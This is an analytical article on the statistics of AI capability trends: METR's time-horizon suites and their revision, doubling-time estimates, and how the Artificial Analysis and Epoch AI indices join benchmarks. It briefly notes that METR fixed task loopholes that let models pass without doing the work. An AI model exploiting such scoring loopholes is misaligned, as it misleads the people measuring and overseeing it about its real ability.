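Other corrections to the human times would increase them. Using an ordinary average instead of a geometric one would lengthen tasks by about 25%, according to the METR note of January. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote almost all the code for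 this blog post, so the exact figures need checking, but they fit the earlier argument that shared errors affect levels more than slopes. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short compared with short ones and could change the doubling time.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

All of METR's alternative curves use human time as the measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He used item response theory and a flexible curve to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. His estimates also predicted held-out results better.

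Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the first suite, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 had a horizon of about 9 minutes and o1 had one of 39 minutes, so a large part of that increase was in the easier range. The doubling time can correctly describe growth in human hours and still mislead readers about how steadily the models improved.

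### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, frontier horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. Critics pointed out that the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so each accounted for about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Its failure on all of the handful of tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity exercises, lowered the whole curve.

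The critics also argued that because short descriptions of the tasks are public, developers could train a model on similar work and lengthen its horizon, even unintentionally. They suspected that the exponential trend came from the S-curve itself, since a model's overall score and the distribution of task lengths are enough to reproduce the trend.

In a January note, METR's researchers agree that their suite, though originally large enough, now has too few tasks of more than two hours to test future models. Writing and timing tasks was so expensive that the team did only as much as it needed for the main result, the rate of growth over several years on tasks whose lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The researchers advise against reading anything into whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

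This defends the long-run slope well, but it is weaker for 2025 alone, when the frontier models' time-horizon estimates depended heavily on the same 14 tasks. The note also acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress seemed to speed up that year.

The suspicion about the S-curve is less convincing. A METR researcher replied that many other curves, including a deliberately crude one, produce the same exponential trend. The formula converts a score into hours, but it doesn't affect when a model reaches that score. If models had stopped passing new tasks in 2024, the line would have flattened whichever curve METR used.

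The worry that developers trained models on tasks like those in the suite is harder to dismiss. Most models performed similarly on private and public tasks, which suggests that they had not memorised the public ones. But training on similar tasks would improve performance on both, so this comparison can't detect it. The January note acknowledges that companies can turn almost any automatically graded task into training material, so such tasks may overstate how well models do at ordinary work.

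### Claude Mythos Preview

As models improved, the gap in the suite moved to longer tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026), but METR already described it as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, The Decoder reported. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

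Five tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely. If a model has an even chance of passing each one and there is no other evidence, the standard error of its success rate is about 22 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size changes the horizon by a factor of roughly five in either direction. The published interval is narrower because METR also uses the shorter tasks, but those tasks inform a 16-hour horizon only through the assumed shape of the curve. Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one, because a model often gets the same result each time. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

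The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the long-run rate. It includes Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than the overlap suggests. The measurement is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do long software tasks, but weak evidence about whether progress was speeding up. A lower bound also can't be plotted on a trend line as an ordinary point. Plotting it at 16 hours makes progress look too slow if the true value is 40, and leaving it out removes the strongest model from the chart.

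METR's updated chart of November 2026 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so the problem of noisy human times remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

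## Changing the tasks: METR's move from its first suite to its second

In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite, TH1, with the larger TH1.1 and retested some older models. The models had not changed, so any difference between a model's two results must come from the test or from chance. The revision is therefore a natural experiment on how much a trend line depends on its tasks.

### What METR changed

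METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were unchanged from TH1. All the new tasks came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, which had also supplied part of the first suite. The new tasks were not in the original study but later passed METR's quality checks.

Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring code, and loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and the human times of 26, with 13 tasks in both groups. In total, it removed or edited 68 of the original 170 tasks, or 40%. Some of the edits may have been minor, but this is a lot of repair work for a suite less than a year old.

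The additional tasks of eight hours or more made the horizon estimates for strong models look more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1. The number of long tasks with only estimated human times therefore rose from 8 to 26, and the intervals don't account for errors in those estimated times. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affected only the long tasks, it would mainly shift the horizons of the strongest models and so change the slope of the trend line.

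### GPT-4 down, GPT-5 up

METR's comparison gives readings on both suites for these seven models:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

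Both columns predate METR's March 2026 correction, so they can be compared directly. The TH1 values for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are slightly lower than the 110 and 59 minutes in the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

The seven models rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between their horizons change. On TH1, the later version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than one and a half times as long as that of the version from eight months earlier. On TH1.1 the two horizons are nearly the same, so that apparent progress disappears. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice GPT-5's on TH1 and one and a half times GPT-5's on TH1.1.

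Stronger models did not consistently gain more. Opus 4.5 is the strongest of the seven, yet it gained less than o3, GPT-5 or Opus 4. OpenAI's two recent models gained 29% and 55%, while Anthropic's three gained between 7% and 18%. The new tasks may suit OpenAI's models better, but five models are too few to tell, and some of the difference is due to chance in individual runs.

METR switched to different test software at the same time, which could account for some of the movement. METR attributes most of it to the tasks and random noise, and a smaller experiment supports this. METR tested three models on both sets of tasks with the old software. From the old tasks to the new, GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 56, and o3 rose from 94 to 116. With the new software, GPT-4o again fell and o3 again rose. The doubling time between GPT-4o and o3 was about a fifth shorter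 on the new tasks with either software, so the software change doesn't explain that difference. These figures are rough because METR rounds some of the readings to whole minutes.

### Doubling times on the two suites

Lower readings for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper. METR published these doubling times, with 95% intervals for three of them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
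|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days, partly from TH1 readings |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite. The doubling time fell by about a fifth, but the growth rate, which is its inverse, rose by 26%. This took annual growth in horizons since 2023 from 4.6-fold on TH1 to 6.9-fold on TH1.1. The line since 2024 is similarly steeper on TH1.1 than on TH1, by 23%. On both suites, it is about one and a half times as steep as the line since 2023.

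Two models are enough to see how the tilt arises. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 877 days later.

- On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes. That is a factor of 25.6, or 4.68 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 188 days.
- On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is a factor of 61, or 5.93 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 148 days.

The new suite adds 1.26 doublings over the same period. GPT-4's lower reading contributes half of them and GPT-5's higher reading the other half.

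The same calculation for other pairs gives very different results:

| From | To | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 188 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 172 days | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 102 days | 188 days |

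The two suites show almost the same progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, because the change of suite raised both models' readings by about the same percentage. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the new suite shows much slower progress than the old one. Judged by those two models alone, progress in late 2025 would have looked very fast on the old suite and close to the earlier long-run rate on the new one. A fitted line is less erratic because it averages over more models, but a single year's releases include few models to average.

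### The models that METR did not test again

The close match between the long-run doubling times, 195.8 and 196.5 days, is weak evidence that the long-run trend holds when the tasks change, because METR did not test any model from before 2023 on the new suite. Its long-run TH1.1 trend line combines the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements for later models.

Those three early readings strongly affect the slope because they are so much earlier than the others. From GPT-2, released in February 2019, to GPT-5, TH1 shows 12.0 doublings, with a doubling time of 197 days. If GPT-5's reading rises by 55% and GPT-2's stays the same, the total becomes 12.6 doublings and the doubling time falls to 187 days. A rise of this size made a large difference over 29 months, but it is small compared with twelve doublings over six and a half years.

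GPT-4's fall has even less effect on the slope of the long line, because a low point near the middle mostly shifts the whole line down instead of tilting it. The 2024 models come after the middle, so lower readings such as GPT-4o's probably cancelled out much of the steepening from the 2025 models. METR found that the joined line fits its points slightly less well than the old one did. The early readings are unchanged, the middle ones are lower and the latest ones are higher, so the points curve upwards more, although the average slope is the same.

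Reusing the old readings may still have been reasonable. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds depends mainly on very short tasks, and METR's additions all came from HCAST, whose tasks take longer. GPT-2 would almost certainly fail another hour-long task, and the fitted curve already predicts that failure, so the result would barely change its horizon. This argument is weaker for GPT-3.5 because it is the closest of the three to GPT-4, and GPT-4's readings fell by a third or more. If GPT-2's horizon had also fallen by 35%, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would be about 178 days.

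METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 readings and left out the rest for practical reasons. Companies had withdrawn some of them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Some models were so far behind the frontier at release that they could hardly affect the trend.

METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI retired them, using the old test software. The calculation above starts from that GPT-4 run. Without it, METR would have had to drop the model or reuse its old measurement of 5.4 minutes. Combining that with GPT-5's new measurement of 214 minutes gives a doubling time of 165 days instead of 148, so METR would have missed half of the change in the trend's slope.

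The two lines since 2023 also include different models. The TH1 data has 17 models that set a record when they came out, and the TH1.1 data had 11 in January. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set records on TH1, but METR had no TH1.1 readings for them when it published the comparison. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February, according to the update log on its page of current readings. The missing models may account for some of the difference between the fitted lines, but they can't explain the tilt between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because METR tested both models on both suites.

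The latest models METR measured on TH1 are from November 2025, and it has measured later models on TH1.1. Opus 4.5 is the strongest model in the comparison between the suites, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview would have scored on the old tasks. As a result, TH1.1 measurements near that suite's ceiling can't be checked against TH1 measurements of the same models.

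### Why the new tasks gave a steeper line

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite, so it accepts a small change in what it measures.

Adding longer tasks would not by itself change the trend line's slope if METR's S-curve were exactly right, because the curve already accounts for how long each task takes people. The slope can change if the new and edited tasks are harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length. GPT-4's shorter horizon suggests that the new and edited tasks of a few minutes are harder for AI than the old ones. GPT-5's longer horizon suggests that the new and edited tasks of several hours are easier for their length, or that METR overestimated how long they take people.

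The S-curve is only an approximation, though, so the mix of task lengths probably had some effect too. Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. All four of GPT-4's readings lie in that range, which helps to explain why they moved so far. If a model does almost as well on 20-minute tasks as on 3-minute tasks, a few extra failures can move the point where its curve crosses 50% by several minutes. The 57% fall in GPT-4's horizon may therefore reflect only a small difference in its measured ability. This doesn't explain the change for GPT-5, whose readings of about two and a quarter and three and a half hours are well above that range.

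Part of the tilt may come from correcting scoring errors. An error that rejects right answers lowers strong models' scores most, since weak models rarely produce right answers. Fixing such errors would raise GPT-5 more than GPT-4, and the resulting steeper line would be more accurate. But if the line is steeper because the added tasks suit recent models better, neither doubling time is more correct, because each describes progress on a different mix of tasks.

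METR's quality checks could have unintentionally changed that mixture. Long tasks are easier to check when the instructions are clear and a program can score the result, and AI systems also tend to do well on such tasks. Long tasks with vague goals are more likely to fail the checks. A suite that grows this way could end up with long tasks that are unusually easy for AI.

Three fits to the same models would separate these possibilities: one to the original 170 tasks, one to the 155 surviving tasks as corrected, and one to all 228. Comparing the first two fits would show the effect of the repairs, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the additions. A fit to the 102 untouched tasks would also show how much results vary between runs when the tasks stay the same. METR has published the data from both suites, so outsiders can attempt this too.

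A fixed rule for selecting tasks would make the next revision easier to interpret, because a jump in the readings would be harder to attribute to the choice of tasks. METR could, for example, keep the same proportions of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work at each task length, and choose the tasks before any model attempts them. This would be difficult for long tasks, since METR has struggled to find enough usable ones of any kind. It also wouldn't settle whether those proportions are right.

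### Overlapping intervals

The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old estimate of 165 days falls outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. The evidence that the two suites agree therefore looks weak.

The old interval shows how much the doubling time might vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind. METR warns that this is different from how much it should change between TH1 and TH1.1. TH1.1 keeps 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unchanged, so chance in task selection affects both suites in largely the same way. If TH1 happened to contain a few tasks that made GPT-4 look strong, TH1.1 probably contains most of them too. The two estimates should therefore differ by less than two independent ones would.

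A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the standard error of their difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

On a logarithmic scale, METR's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.125 for the TH1 doubling time and 0.104 for TH1.1, and the gap between the two estimates is 0.234. If every task counted equally, the correlation would be the number of shared tasks divided by √(170 × 228):

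| Tasks treated as shared | Correlation | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 |
| The 102 untouched tasks | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| All 155 surviving tasks | 0.79 | 3.0 |

Chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 standard errors but would rarely produce one of 3. The right figure is probably between the last two rows, since an edited task is only partly the same as the original. The calculation ignores METR's task weights and the difference in the models behind each line, so it can't give a proper significance level. Still, the change looks too large to put down to chance in which tasks were picked, which fits METR's view that the new tasks differ systematically from the old.

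The change from 165 to 131 days also understates how far apart the results from two reasonable suites could be, because these two share many tasks. More than two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, edited or unchanged. METR wrote or chose the rest under similar standards, from a collection it had already used. A different team starting from scratch would use different tasks and choose them differently, and METR's interval of 129 to 211 days accounts only for the difference in tasks.

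### The update of November 2026

As of mid-August 2026, the latest entry on METR's page of current readings was Claude Mythos Preview, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. On 20 November, METR published new results in a post by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

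Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

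The article also says that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, but the long-run figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023, so the article seems to pair the first chart with a rate from a later suite and a shorter period.

METR's new long tasks extend the range of human times upwards, so they raise the same problem as the move from TH1 to TH1.1, in a harder form. The newest models pass nearly all the old tasks, so those tasks can't link them to earlier models very well. GPT-5 would probably fail most tasks that take a person several days, so the best models for linking the old and new tasks are somewhat stronger ones, such as Opus 4.6. METR can use those only while their developers still offer them. If the estimated human times for the new tasks are too long, the newest models' horizons will rise while the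 older ones' hardly move, and the trend line will steepen again.

The judgement tasks are even harder to place on the same trend line, because people have to decide what counts as a passing research idea or evaluation. The evaluation-design task also can't show a trend until some model produces a useful evaluation.

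## Joining many benchmarks into one index

METR can add a task to its suite only if it has some idea of how long the task takes a person. A composite index doesn't need that estimate and can include any benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, so its maintainers can keep adding harder tests as old ones saturate. Joining the new tests to the old ones is the hard part. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changes the benchmarks in its index and starts a new version. Epoch AI keeps a single scale and compares old and new benchmarks using models tested on both.

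### Starting a new version

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. By late July, the index combined nine tests and Fable 5 scored 60, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The drop came from the change in the index, not from a decline in Fable 5, which scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in both months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell further, from 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index to 53 on version 4.3.

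Replacing one test is enough to cause a drop of this size. Suppose an index is a plain average of ten tests, and a model scores 95% on one of them. If a harder test replaces that one and the model scores 20% on it, the average falls by 7.5 points.

These drops make comparisons across versions misleading. Claude Opus 5 came out in July with a score of 61, almost four points below Fable 5's score from June. On the July version, though, Opus 5 scores one point higher than Fable 5.

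Comparisons within a version work well because Artificial Analysis also publishes that version's scores for older models. Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by about three and a half points in June and by four in July. A published score also stays the same while its version exists. But each new version interrupts the long trend line. To continue it, Artificial Analysis would have to run old models on every new test, and some of those models are no longer available. Testing is also expensive. A full run of the June version cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8.

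### The formula behind the ECI

Epoch AI's index can reuse published results, so a new benchmark doesn't require anyone to run every old model again. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the S-curve from item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope.

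The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go quickly from solving almost none to solving almost all, and the slope is steep. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must improve by about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, frontier scores would stay in this useful range for about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

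A benchmark with a steeper slope measures capability more precisely until it saturates. Near the middle of the range, an error of four percentage points in the score changes the implied capability by 0.8 points on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, and by 2 points on WeirdML. But a benchmark with a shallower slope overlaps with more of its successors, so it is more useful for linking tests over time.

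Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. Using averages makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, the same questions would count about twice as much.

### Fitting everything at once

Nobody knows any of the three numbers in advance. A benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Although each definition depends on the other, the overlap in the data makes it possible to estimate the numbers together, because each model's capability has to fit its scores on several benchmarks at once.

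Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjusted all these values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The fit takes a few seconds. It uses no release dates or training costs, so a steady rise in capability over time is a result rather than an assumption.

The original data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. On average, each model had about seven scores and each benchmark had 35. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 free parameters from these scores. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such a model would do little to link them. Epoch AI had run a few of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way. The other results came from outside sources, which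 often used different harnesses for different models.

### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. If every capability and difficulty rises by 10, the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubles while every slope halves. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Someone has to choose both, as the Celsius scale originally took its zero and unit from the freezing and boiling points of water.

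Ho and colleagues set their scale using one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, which they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI instead sets these models at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's original 1.60 converts to 125 and o3's 2.51 to about 147, both close to their current ECI values.

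Neither anchor has any uncertainty, because Epoch AI fixes their values by convention. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to the anchors, and tends to be wider the further the model is from them. On 1 September 2026, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to the upper anchor, was about 2 points wide. It was 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and 18 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023. LLaMA-7B's interval is probably so wide partly because data on early models is scarce.

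Changing the estimate for an anchor model changes the other models' scores. Suppose new results suggest that GPT-5 is one point better than previously thought, relative to the other models. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, the gap between the anchors, which would have grown to 21 points, is rescaled to 20. Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 160.9, and the rate of progress would fall from 14 points a year to 13.3. GPT-4, which is just below the lower anchor, would move by less than 0.2 points.

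The upper anchor has already changed slightly in meaning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defined it as GPT-5 at medium effort and described keeping both anchor values as the "rough plan". Epoch AI now publishes one value per model, based on the model's best result across settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. This should matter little for GPT-5, since its medium and high settings were only 0.4 points apart in an early edition of the index. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

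### Handing over from an old benchmark to a new one

In this invented example, testers move from an old benchmark to a new one, both with a slope of 0.2. The old benchmark has a difficulty of 130. The new one has a true difficulty of 150, which the testers are trying to find.

- A bridging model scores 88% on the old benchmark. On the S-curve, that puts it 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 140.
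- The same model scores 12% on the new benchmark, which puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark must therefore be at 150.
- A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 150.

Now suppose the testers record 8% instead of 12%, a difference of two answers on a 50-question benchmark. The bridging model seems to be 12.2 points below the new benchmark, so the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises to 152.2. The later model still scores 50%, so its estimated capability also becomes 152.2. Every other model tested only on the new benchmark moves up by 2.2 points too, about two months of progress at the recent pace.

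This error makes the trend line steeper only where the two benchmarks join. If models really improve by 14 points a year, two models a year apart would appear to differ by 16.2 points if the join fell between them. Over five years, the same error would raise the measured rate only to 14.4 points a year. A long trend line contains several joins, though. Four independent errors of this typical size would add up to about 4.4 points, because some would cancel out, or to 8.8 points if all four went in the same direction.

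How much damage a misread score does depends on where the bridging model is on the curve:

| Correct score on the new benchmark | Recorded score | Error in difficulty | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.8 points | 3 weeks |
| 12% | 8% | 2.2 points | 2 months |
| 5% | 1% | 8.3 points | 7 months |

An early edition of the index has a weak bridge between GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. Epoch AI lists five models with scores on both. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the competition problems. GPT-4o mini and the original GPT-4 had almost the same overall capability (126.1 and 125.7), but GPT-4o mini solved 7% of the competition problems and GPT-4 only 1%. With a slope of 0.2, these two scores would give estimates of OTIS Mock AIME's difficulty almost ten points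 apart.

The ECI can connect GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME through more than those five models. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, and those between the two in difficulty can connect them in smaller steps. The joint fit uses all these connections together, so one bad score usually has much less influence than in the invented example.

That protection disappears when few results connect two groups of benchmarks. According to an online profile titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. So few results link the internal and public data that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

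### Bridging models with uneven skills

Even an accurate score can give a misleading link between benchmarks if the bridging model is unusually good at what the new benchmark tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images, while Gemini models did better.

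Suppose the bridging model in the invented example has an overall capability of 140 but performs at 145 on coding. On a new coding benchmark with a difficulty of 150, it would score 27% instead of 12%. The benchmark would then seem to have a difficulty of 145, and later models without this advantage would be rated 5 points too low. Using several bridging models from different companies reduces this risk, but the risk remains if they all share the same strengths.

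*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside extension of the method, points to people as an extreme case, since most do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on benchmarks like GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. Linking those two benchmarks through people would therefore give a very different answer from linking them through models. The extension uses four measures of skill instead of one.

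### Why new benchmarks tend to look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the available scores come from the flat lower end of the curve.

Near the bottom of the curve, score errors of the same size don't cancel out. Suppose a model should score 5% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. If it scores 1%, the estimated difficulty is 8.3 points too high. If it scores 9%, the estimate is only 3.2 points too low. The average of the two estimates is still about 2.5 points too high. Fitting many models together should reduce this bias, but it can't replace the missing scores from the middle of the curve.

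Low scores also make it hard to estimate a benchmark's slope. Suppose a model with an ECI of 140 scores 5% and a model with an ECI of 150 scores 15%. The curve through those two scores has a slope of 0.12 and a difficulty of 164. If the stronger model had scored 20%, the slope would be 0.16 and the difficulty 159. A slope that is too shallow also exaggerates the difference in capability between the top models.

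The estimates become more reliable once stronger models score between about 20% and 80%. If a benchmark turns out to be easier than it looked, the estimated abilities of earlier models that seemed strong because of it also fall. The newest part of a trend line is the most likely to change in this way, because estimates for recent models depend more on recent benchmarks. A sudden rise just after several very hard benchmarks enter the index is therefore weak evidence of faster progress until models score higher on them.

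### The current version and its entry rule

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty instead of a single best estimate. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. During the fit, Epoch AI temporarily sets the scale's zero and unit by making the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then shifts and rescales every plausible solution so that the anchors are at 130 and 150.

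The new version also treats noise differently. The original method counted a miss of four percentage points the same at any score. The current one uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, in which the expected noise becomes smaller towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the score the formula predicts and s is the noise at a predicted score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates s separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence. If s is 10 percentage points, the expected noise is 6.5 points at a predicted score of 12% and 2 points at 1%.

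The beta distribution gives low and high scores more weight than the original fit did. In the original fit, a score of 12% had less than a fifth of the influence of a score of 50% on a model's estimated capability. With the beta distribution and the same s, it has nearly half. These weights use the data better if the noise really does shrink near 0% and 100%. If low scores are noisier than that, for example because harnesses differ, they will influence the result too much. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% don't fit the distribution, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%.

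To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI converts the scores to a common scale. Epoch AI's FAQ gives a looser rule that requires only four benchmark results, whatever the scores. A model with three scores between 10% and 90% and ten scores of 95% would qualify only under the looser rule. The index keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those outside the 10% to 90% range.

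The stricter rule shows that the ECI depends on unsaturated benchmarks even though its scale has no maximum. If a new model scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks, Epoch AI couldn't give it a value until the model had results on harder tests. The rule applies only to models, so a new benchmark can enter the index with scores of 2% or 3% from models that qualify through other tests. Its difficulty may then still be very uncertain.

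### Why past scores change

Unlike METR's time horizons, ECI values depend on one another. When a new model's results change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, they also change the estimated capability of every model tested on it, which in turn changes the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks used to test those models.

The early edition with the GSM8K scores covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The table compares that edition's estimates with those of 1 September 2026 to show how far they have moved. Where the early edition lists several settings for a model, the table uses the highest value.

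| Model | Early edition | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |

All the models between the anchors moved closer to GPT-5 in score. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and the gap between their scores fell from 5.7 points to 2.9, which halves the measured rate of progress between the two releases. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell by only 2%, from 24.3 to 23.8 points.

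Some of these changes probably come from the switch to one value per model, because a model's best results may come from different settings. Others may reflect new benchmarks or corrected difficulties. GPT-5's lead in the early edition may have been too large because the hardest benchmarks had few good scores at the time. The published values alone are not enough to separate these causes.

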